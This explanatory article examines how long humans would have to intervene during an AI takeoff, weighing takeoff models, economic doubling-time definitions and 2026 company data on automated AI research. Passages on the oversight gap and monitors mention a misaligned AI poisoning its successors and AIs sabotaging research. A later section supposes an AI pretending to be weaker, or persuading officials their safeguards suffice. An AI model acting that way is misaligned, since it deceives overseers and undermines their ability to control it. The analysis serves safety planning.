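# How long humans would have to intervene during an AI takeoff

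## What an intervention window is

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a substantial share of valuable cognitive work to far exceeding humans at nearly all of it. Nobody has seen one, but researchers take the possibility seriously because AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. If they came to do all of it, years of progress might happen in months. During a takeoff, a company could still halt a training run, or several governments could agree to slow down, but either step would take time to arrange. The intervention window is the part of a takeoff when people can still start such an action in time to change the outcome. Its length depends on how fast AI improves and how long people need to organise.

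*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with 22 authors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, collects the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and writing code is only part of research. Still, such figures are why people who once treated takeoff as a thought experiment now ask how many months they would have to intervene.

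### Where the question came from

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wanted this to happen soon, and wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building the machine early. His argument explains why progress would speed up, but does not determine whether the explosion would take a week or a generation.

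Good also attached a condition, which the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. The machine would be the last invention people need make, "provided that the machine is docile enough to tell us" how to control it. If the machine solved the problem of control for us, the time humans have to solve it would hardly matter. Good thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but a mistake about when a takeoff begins is not evidence about how long one lasts.

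The philosopher Nick Bostrom made duration the central question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), measuring from the point where a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult to the point where it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists his three speeds: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom distinguished them partly by what people could do in the time available. In a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties, train experts and learn from failed attempts. In a moderate takeoff, people could use existing institutions to respond but would have too little time to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, people could take only very simple or preplanned actions, and they might notice nothing until it was over.

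Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likelier than a slow one. He wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, a point Bostrom called the crossover, each gain in intelligence increases optimisation power. If recalcitrance does not rise to match, growth accelerates.

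The guide questions whether the argument works, and objects mainly to the step that brings the crossover close. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the company saves 0.05% of its labour and makes its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. A loop that weak takes a very long time to matter. The arithmetic is now out of date, because a company whose AI writes most of its code gets far more help from its own product. Another objection, which the guide credits to the writer Kevin Kelly, holds up better. Faster thinking may not speed up progress much, because progress soon has to wait for slower things such as experiments.

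Using Bostrom's categories, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord concluded that a slow takeoff leaves more time for safety work, so they would generally push towards one wherever there is a chance of influencing the outcome. They also expected a slow takeoff to produce many competing developers, and were unsure whether that is good overall. A slow takeoff gives people more months to intervene but requires more parties to agree.

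### How AI could speed up AI research

AI progress comes from more and better chips, better software, and more research labour to find further improvements. Software here means training algorithms, data and methods for getting more out of a finished model.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, combines chips and software in a single quantity, effective compute, which is the amount of physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If one arithmetic operation with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, it counts as ten. A company that triples its chips while its software becomes ten times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. This measure depends on the assumption that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, so better ideas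 only reduce the amount needed. It does not account for new methods that can do things the old ones could not do with any number of chips.

Research labour is the source that AI could change most abruptly, because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate how much work those copies could do, starting from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as a researcher's working day. OpenAI could therefore generate 20 million researcher-days of work every day, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing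 power than present systems. It also doesn't account for talent, and Chan and colleagues note that a vast number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

The software feedback loop begins when AI systems of this kind work on AI itself. If one of them finds a more efficient algorithm, the company can use the same chips to train a more capable model or run more copies of the one it has. These better or more numerous AI researchers then look for the next improvement, still without adding chips.

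AI could also improve chip designs or build chip factories, but those loops are slower. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares the delays. Training a leading model takes about three months, and adjustments after training take much less. Once a better chip is designed, factories need many months to produce a new stock of chips. New chip factories take years to build. The software loop could therefore give people the least time to intervene. It would also be the hardest to see from outside, because changes to training methods happen inside a company, while factory construction is visible.

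A feedback loop can keep running but weaken over time. Chan and colleagues list the things that slow it: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need chips, training needs data, some tasks resist automation, and long training runs can't be hurried. Whether each round comes faster than the last depends largely on how much extra progress doubling research effort produces, which economists call the returns to research.

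### From the modelled interval to the usable window

A takeoff model estimates the time between two specified levels of AI capability. Davidson's model, for example, gives a median of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. This modelled interval is not a measure of the time people would have to intervene, because the model leaves out parliaments, regulators and company boards, as well as the delays between building an AI and putting it to use.

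To plan around this interval, a policymaker also needs to know the response lag and the point of no return. The response lag is the time institutions need to detect a problem, decide what to do and carry it out. The point of no return is the moment after which human action can no longer change the outcome. Kokotajlo defines it in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* as the day people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and argues that it might come years before the milestones that forecasters usually watch. For instance, a company might hand so much of its research to AI systems that nobody on staff could check or reverse the AI's work, long before any of those systems counts as superintelligent.

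The usable window is what remains after the subtraction:

usable window = time until the point of no return − (time to detect + time to decide + time to implement)

If no point of no return falls inside the modelled interval, the whole interval counts as the time available. For example, if the interval is 18 months and institutions need 3 months to detect that a takeoff is under way, 4 to decide on a response and 6 to implement it, they need 13 months in all. That leaves 5 months of slack, so the process can start as late as month 5 and still finish in time.

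Because the answer is a small difference between two larger numbers, modest errors in either one change it a great deal.

| Case | Months available | Months to detect, decide and implement | Slack in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 18 | 3 + 4 + 6 | 5 |
| Detection takes twice as long | 18 | 6 + 4 + 6 | 2 |
| Point of no return falls in month 12 | 12 | 3 + 4 + 6 | −1 |
| Interval is half as long | 9 | 3 + 4 + 6 | −4 |
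| Interval is half as long again | 27 | 3 + 4 + 6 | 14 |

A negative figure means that a response that starts only when the takeoff does will arrive too late. Few forecasters would claim to know the length of a takeoff to within 50%, and an error of that size changes the result from ample time to far too little.

The months also differ in how much AI changes during them. Suppose that AI capability, on some scale, doubles in the first nine months of the 18 and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The second doubling ends in month 13.5, and all later doublings fall in the final four and a half months. (As Chan and colleagues point out about models of this type, real progress could not complete such a series, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a top speed.) A rule that officials agreed in month 7 would come into force in month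 13, when the systems it governs are more than twice as capable as the ones the officials had in mind. The five months of slack come when capability is changing fastest, so they are worth less than five months at the start.

Each part of the response lag has its own cause. Detection is slow because companies use their newest research systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either miss this use or fail to specify what companies must report. They add that an intelligence explosion has no precise definition yet, so even an official with perfect access would have to judge whether one had begun. Decisions take as long as policymaking ordinarily does. Implementation time varies most, because some measures need only one instruction to a data centre, while others need physical work that AI does little to speed up. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI could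 help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject the vaccine.

The subtraction is only right if these steps happen one after another, and officials can choose to overlap some of them. They can draft orders while the evidence is still coming in, and any work they finish before the takeoff doesn't need to be subtracted. Chan and colleagues also suggest that the takeoff itself could be gentler, for instance if AI became superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it did so in general.

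### What kinds of evidence exist

Evidence on the length of the window comes from two bodies of research that are rarely combined. Economists and AI forecasters study the interval, using growth models, simulations of computing power, measurements of how research effort turns into better software, and detailed scenarios. Historians, lawyers and policy researchers provide evidence on the lag, including how long treaties and laws have taken, how quickly companies and governments reacted when AI systems misbehaved, and how people behave in simulated crises. Estimating the usable window requires a number for both the interval and the lag.

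None of this work is based on an observed takeoff, because none has happened. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think the newest systems are probably getting close. History has no similar case either. The agricultural and industrial revolutions transformed human life over centuries, and people ran them throughout.

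Every estimate of the window's length applies findings from one setting to another. The data on software progress come from years when humans did the research and the stock of chips grew quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of that progress would continue if the stock were fixed. Economists have tested the standard equations for research against growth of a few percent a year, but a takeoff would involve rates many times higher. The record of treaties mostly concerns technologies that changed little during negotiations. Officials in an exercise know that the crisis isn't real.

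AI companies already have some better data. Chan and colleagues want to know how developers divide research spending among human staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, because those shares would help show whether the loop can sustain itself. Some companies voluntarily publish a few such indicators, and each chooses which ones.

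## Choosing when the window opens and closes

To subtract a response lag from the length of a takeoff, forecasters first have to choose which events mark its start and end. Two forecasters who expect the same course of events can report lengths that differ by years if they choose different start or end points.

### The milestones in use

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could readily automate 100%. AI could readily automate a task if a firm could profitably use AI for it after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. The economy could therefore pass the 20% mark while most offices still worked as before.

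The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the forecasting group Kokotajlo belongs to, tracks which workers AI can replace. An Automated Coder (AC) can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best human researcher's taste, meaning their judgement in choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company with a SAR no longer needs human researchers. The next milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence (ASI), which is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. The model estimates general ability from research ability using a conversion that the group calls very rough, so its dates for TED-AI and ASI are less reliable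 than those for AC and SAR.

Other milestones concern the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues ask when AI progress would run at ten times today's pace, so that a year's worth takes about five weeks. On their central estimates, this happens about 17 months after AI takes over all of AI research. They also use the term self-sustaining acceleration, from an economic analysis by Tom Cunningham and others. It begins when AI can keep speeding up AI progress even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stop growing.

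| Clock starts | Clock stops | Length | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | AI could readily automate 100% of them | Median of about 3 years | Davidson |
| AI could readily automate 20% of AI research | AI could readily automate 100% of it | 30% chance of under 3 years | Davidson |
| AI matches human professionals at all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year | Davidson |
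| Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 60% chance of under 3 years | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | TED-AI, then superintelligence | Months in the fastest runs; in others progress stalls until more chips arrive | AI Futures Project |
| Full automation of AI research | Progress at ten times today's pace | About 17 months | Chan and colleagues |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | None named | None given | Cunningham and others |

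Davidson's three-year median and Lifland's 60% cover different periods, though they seem to roughly agree. Lifland's period starts when AI can do all of a company's coding and runs past human level to superintelligence. Davidson's starts when AI can do only a fifth of cognitive work and ends before the step from human level to superintelligence.

### Starting the clock in AI research

In 2023, Davidson gave two sets of odds, one for the whole economy and one for AI research alone. Both assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, and he warned that the numbers were not robust.

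| Tasks that count | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks in the economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| AI research only | 10% | 30% | 70% |

The takeoff looks slower when he counts only AI research because he expects AI research to be automated early. The work is mostly digital, there is plenty of code to learn from, and AI researchers will automate their own jobs before other people's. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it can already do more than 20% of AI research and is helping to speed up its own development. A measure based on the whole economy therefore starts later and misses the slow early part of the takeoff.

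Suppose, for illustration, that AI can do 20% of AI research at the start of 2027 and all of it at the start of 2031. Suppose also that it can do 20% of the economy's tasks at the start of 2029 and all of them at the start of 2032. The window is four years long if measured by AI research and three if measured by the economy's tasks. The first two years of the research window are also the most useful for intervening, since AI is changing more slowly then. Someone who waits for the economy window to open will miss them.

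A government that watches jobs and output would be tracking an even slower indicator of AI progress. If AI does what its developers intend, Davidson weakly expects firms to take around ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, while AI's abilities would cover the same range in about three. He also estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would exist before AI added $3 trillion a year to the world economy, which corresponds to only about 6% of cognitive tasks. Economic statistics could therefore look fairly ordinary even very late in a takeoff.

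### Losing oversight before superintelligence

If the point of no return comes before ASI, a window measured up to ASI is too long. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen through an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much people achieve. Oversight here means both understanding the research and exercising informed control over it.

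Automation can widen the gap between how much checking is needed and how much people can do. Automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour than people do, so there is more to check. Each decision also matters more if the next model is a bigger jump than new models are today. Meanwhile, the staff who check the work write less code themselves and lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Some results might rest on mathematics that nobody at the company can follow, and a company that needs fewer researchers may keep fewer people who could object.

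Some of this pressure is already visible at Anthropic, where human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the company's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion that month, or about one in 47,000. A second automated system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people looked at about 50. These figures don't show how much the monitors missed.

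Once a company has a SAR, its remaining staff would depend on AI to check whether the AI's research is sound. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from its developers', could "poison" the development of its successors. If that happened at the SAR stage, an order to stop at the TED-AI stage would come too late to prevent it.

Suppose the window opens when AC arrives in month 0, SAR arrives in month 8 and ASI in month 24, and institutions need 13 months to respond. They have 11 months to spare if the window closes at ASI, but are 5 months short if it closes at SAR.

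There is also a serious case that people would keep control well past TED-AI. AI systems are easier to audit than human employees because they leave extensive logs of their work, and a company can watch them continuously, which staff would never accept. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that automated research could produce better oversight tools and free people's time to use them. Anthropic describes a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more while humans still set the direction, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes it is on this path. Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity, partly because people would be trying to prevent that. If operators control the data centre an AI runs in, they can still switch it off when it outperforms every expert, so even ASI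 might not close the window.

The two cases differ on whether people can trust AI to check other AI, since people couldn't read the output of tens of thousands of agents themselves. Chan and colleagues call this an unsolved challenge and add that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. Until that changes, planners would be safer ending the window at SAR. If they end it too late, an order to stop may no longer work, which is worse than preparing sooner than necessary.

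### What companies measured in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that, by its own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI trends, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that the AL4 share was under 1% in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

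The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how the company got the number. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and listed about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted these into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and separate Claude models assigned the automation levels.

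Davidson's research clock starts at 20% automation, and Anthropic's figure is 26% if AL4 counts as automation. In that case, the clock started at Anthropic some time between March and August 2026. If only AL5 counts, the share is zero and the clock has not started. The two measures do not match exactly, since Davidson asks what AI could readily do and Anthropic recorded what AI was doing. Still, reasonable people could disagree today about whether the window is already open.

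The share of work that AI leads does not determine how much faster the work goes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that code output per engineer had risen eightfold, but more code does not necessarily mean faster progress. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, it found that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress, and estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research agreed that AI had not yet doubled the pace but thought a doubling was much closer. Redwood put the actual gain at about 1.55 times, measured as if the same staff simply worked faster, and guessed that around 5 times would be enough to double progress.

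METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced a later outside estimate in November after working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw data on training and computing power and test results for unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to account for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. An AI-driven doubling is therefore within METR's range but above its central estimate.

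METR gave reasons why the figure could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The estimate could prove too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further. Researchers at Anthropic still used Claude mainly as an assistant, but in informal Slack polls some of them thought the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which is a good reason not to rely on staff's estimates of their own productivity.

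OpenAI took a different approach, announcing on 6 September that it had built an automated research intern. This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) backs the claim with usage records. In mid-August, the research staff's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work researchers hand over and does not mean that each has three replacements.

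OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates, which exclude cases where the classifier was uncertain, generally rose from January to July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's record on real research tasks as flat. Either way, the "intern" still often needs help with half a day's work, and OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal part of what agents produce.

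### Whether anyone would notice the start

A sudden bend in the trend of test scores is easy to misread, though it is the sign of a takeoff most people would look for. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of benchmarks began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. AI companies train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone who treated a near-doubling in the rate of improvement as the start of a takeoff would have raised the alarm then.

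The size of a bend also depends on where the analyst puts it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's trend line for the months up to Claude Mythos Preview. Progress after the break is 1.86 times as fast if the break is placed at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it is placed at the next model, Opus 4.6. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, weighed the same jump alongside revenue and the price of computing power in May 2026. He concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much. He also warned that one strong model might just reflect an unusually large training run.

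Self-sustaining acceleration would be even harder to spot. Observing it directly would require holding a company's chips and staff fixed and checking whether progress kept speeding up, which no company in a race will volunteer to do. At OpenAI, for example, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as the use of agents grew, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

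Experts also disagree about what they would be looking for. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants considered automated AI research a possible source of major strategic surprise, while others considered it a mundane extension of existing software tools. Someone with the second view could see the AL4 share rise from 1% to 26% without alarm.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators so that people needn't rely on any single one. The easiest to collect help show whether the window has opened. They include the number of researchers, how a company divides its computing power between activities, and the share of its research budget spent on computing. If that share rises, machines may be replacing people, though it would also rise if the company simply bought more chips.

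Indicators of whether the window is closing take more work to measure. The most direct one requires a company to recheck code and analyses that AI produced and compare the share with defects under different levels of human review. Another is the number of attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour, which a company can count only after it has defined such attempts and built the means to detect them. A company that tracks only what is easy to measure would learn that it had entered a takeoff but have little idea how long its staff could still control it.

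Outsiders know less than developers do. Anthropic removed from METR's public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Confidential reporting to governments would avoid that problem. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest starting with how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, and how companies divide their computing power and spending.

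## Defining takeoff speed by economic doubling times

Figures for the size of the world economy are public, unlike a company's research records. In a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using them to tell slow takeoffs from fast ones. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Christiano expected a slow takeoff.

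Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. So even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense means an economy growing more than six times as fast as it does now.

A four-year doubling doesn't guarantee policymakers four years of warning, because the definition doesn't fix how growth is distributed over those years. Growth of 19% every year doubles output in four years, and so does growth of 5%, 10%, 25% and then 39%. Suppose officials treat any year of at least 10% growth as the alarm, statisticians publish the figure three months after the year ends, and institutions then need ten months to decide on a response and implement it, as in the earlier worked example.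 The response would be in place 23 months before output finishes doubling on the steady path, but only 11 months before on the accelerating one.

| Growth in the four years | Alarm year ends | Time left before the one-year doubling can begin | Slack after 3 months for statistics and 10 for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19%, 19%, 19%, 19% | After year 1 | 36 months | 23 months |
| 5%, 10%, 25%, 39% | After year 2 | 24 months | 11 months |

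Either way, officials have enough time, provided that the point of no return doesn't come before the one-year doubling begins.

### Testing the definition on a simulated takeoff

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list median doubling times to which the definition can be applied. They come from his simulation, in which AI attracts investment and speeds up work on chips and software. The growth rates below are converted from his doubling times.

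| Years before AI could readily automate all tasks | World output doubles in | Equivalent growth per year | AI software doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% | 2.9 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% | 0.2 years |

This may not count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, which requires a whole four-year period in which output doubles. If the doubling time shrinks by a steady proportion between the dates in the table, growth reaches an annual rate of 19% about 3.2 years before full automation and 100% about 1.3 years before, only about two years later.

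Between two years and one year before full automation, output rises by about 77%, which is not quite a doubling. The first one-year doubling therefore starts slightly later, about 1.8 years before full automation. Over the four years before that doubling starts, output rises by about 84%. This is also short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast, but only just. Other reasonable ways of filling the gaps between Davidson's dates give 74% and 92% instead of 84%, so the takeoff would still count as fast.

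This result is only a rough guide, partly because the calculation extends the curve slightly past Davidson's last date. It also relies on medians from many simulation runs with different assumptions. The median run five years before full automation may not be the median run one year before, so possibly no single run passes through all four medians. Finding out how often the simulation produces a slow takeoff would require testing each run separately.

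Still, Davidson built no sudden jumps into the model, and its result is near the boundary between slow and fast takeoff anyway. Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because technology usually improves smoothly, but smooth progress can evidently be fast enough to count as a fast takeoff by his definition.

The simulation also assumes that people deploy AI as soon as they develop it. A constant delay would move all the growth later without changing its pattern. However, Christiano expects the delay to shrink as AI improves, because more capable systems need less help to fit into a business. The gains from early systems would then reach the economy late and the gains from later ones almost immediately, so more of the growth would fall into a short period, pushing the result further towards a fast takeoff.

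### What would make a takeoff slow or fast

Christiano's definition classifies takeoffs by speed but doesn't predict which kind will happen. Predicting that requires an assumption about how quickly AI's contribution to the economy grows.

A comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano himself, shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose AI can do anything a human worker can, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81 of a unit, so AI alone raised the total from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output takes the increase past a doubling, so the takeoff is slow by a small margin.

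If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces half as much as humans, because total output then grows from 1.5 to 3 times human output in a year. Over the previous four years, AI added only about 50% to output. Even with ordinary growth of 3% a year, output didn't double in those four years, so the takeoff is fast.

Christiano thought AI's economic output was growing more than threefold a year when he wrote, but he expected several things to slow the takeoff. Humans and AI produce more together than separately, which raises output early. Researchers also need chips and experiments, and these don't multiply as fast as AI workers do. But companies might assign a large share of AI systems to AI research, where few humans work. AI could then speed up its own progress once its output matched that of millions of people, long before it matched that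 of billions. Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, with most of the increase in cases close to the boundary. He gave a much more abrupt takeoff less than a 10% chance.

He also noted that the same events could count as slow or fast depending on how economists value AI research relative to other mental work. A similar problem affects any measure of output based on a fixed basket of goods. If AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper, the whole basket costs 55% of its old price. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about 50%. Measured output per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, although the second technology is far more productive.

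### Whether growth would warn people in time

Christiano expects a warning because he thinks that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse but still very valuable one. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier another company could have raised half as much, trained a weaker system and made enormous profits from it. He argues that competition for those profits would spread AI through the economy before the most dangerous systems existed.

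A change that large would affect wages, prices and tax revenue in many countries at once, so governments could notice it without access to a company's secrets. As Alexander explains, people would have time to test AI systems slightly below human level and persuade governments to prepare. But progress would come through ordinary economic and political competition, so no single actor could control the outcome.

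Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, rejected most of this in a debate over the definition (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expected world growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI ended the world, without first reaching 30%, partly because he thought regulation would delay the use of new technology. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add little to output. Likewise, a company might have the technology for a fully self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when its AI caused a catastrophe.

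Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker systems would be nearly as useful as stronger ones. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron triggers slightly less than one further fission on average, and grows if it triggers slightly more. Gradual improvements to a reactor therefore produce a sudden change in its behavior. He thought AI self-improvement could work the same way. Alexander adds that growth might also look normal because a misaligned AI could pretend to be weaker than it was until it was strong enough to act.

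Christiano found it implausible that regulation would hold back every country. He argued that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centres, and that some countries would be willing to build them. He also asked why products worth $100 billion a year didn't appear suddenly if a world-ending system could appear without useful predecessors. Yudkowsky answered that a hostile AI, unlike such products, doesn't need permission or customers.

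In that exchange, Christiano has the stronger argument about the economy as a whole, because Yudkowsky's version requires nearly every country to refuse large gains. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the most advanced systems, because AI companies use these first in their own research, where no regulator has to approve a product and no customer has to reorganise a business. Christiano accepted a related point, that a fast takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day become willing.

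Even a clear signal might not lead to action. Yudkowsky pointed out that during Covid, regulators kept to a leisurely pace and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed.

### Growth and the point of no return

Kokotajlo makes a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. The AI capabilities that speed up growth may differ from the ones that cause humans to lose control, and each takes its own time to have an effect, so there is no reason to expect the two effects to arrive together. For example, an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still be worth the price to a political faction that wanted a superb strategist. Superpowers in a cold war might also keep their best AI off the market. Kokotajlo allows that the point of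 no return could instead come years after growth picks up.

He gives two scenarios in which Christiano's definition would mislead a planner. In one, it takes years to deploy AI widely, so economic growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at around 30%. The definition counts this takeoff as fast, even though profitable early systems and smaller failures have alarmed everyone for years. In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI persuades officials that their safeguards are good enough, and the point of no return passes. The economy then speeds up gradually because the AI is so expensive, so the definition counts the takeoff as slow.

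Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thought people elsewhere had already lost most of their chance to prevent European dominance. But world output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. A commenter replied that growth in Europe was already unusual. Between 1000 and 1500, Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year, while the world's grew by about 0.09%. Between 1500 and 1700, Britain's grew by 0.39% a year. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought.

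They also discussed when an observer would recognise a new era of growth. The commenter imagined American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, and suggested that a cautious observer would accept that something fundamental had changed only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo thought respectable economists could attribute the growth to recovery from a recession or pandemic until about the fifth year of that doubling. Similarly, when Christiano offered to bet that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound after a pandemic. Christiano thought such a year was very likely, but added that it "might be too late to be helpful".

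Davidson's medians show how a response to the growth figures could come too late. With the same interpolation as before, the first year of 10% growth ends a little over four years before full automation. The simulation assumes no delay in deploying AI, however. If output trails AI's abilities by, say, three years, that year ends only about 14 months before full automation. Publishing the figures takes about three months, leaving 11 months for a response that needs ten. If economists spend even two months arguing over whether the growth is a rebound, the response arrives after full automation.

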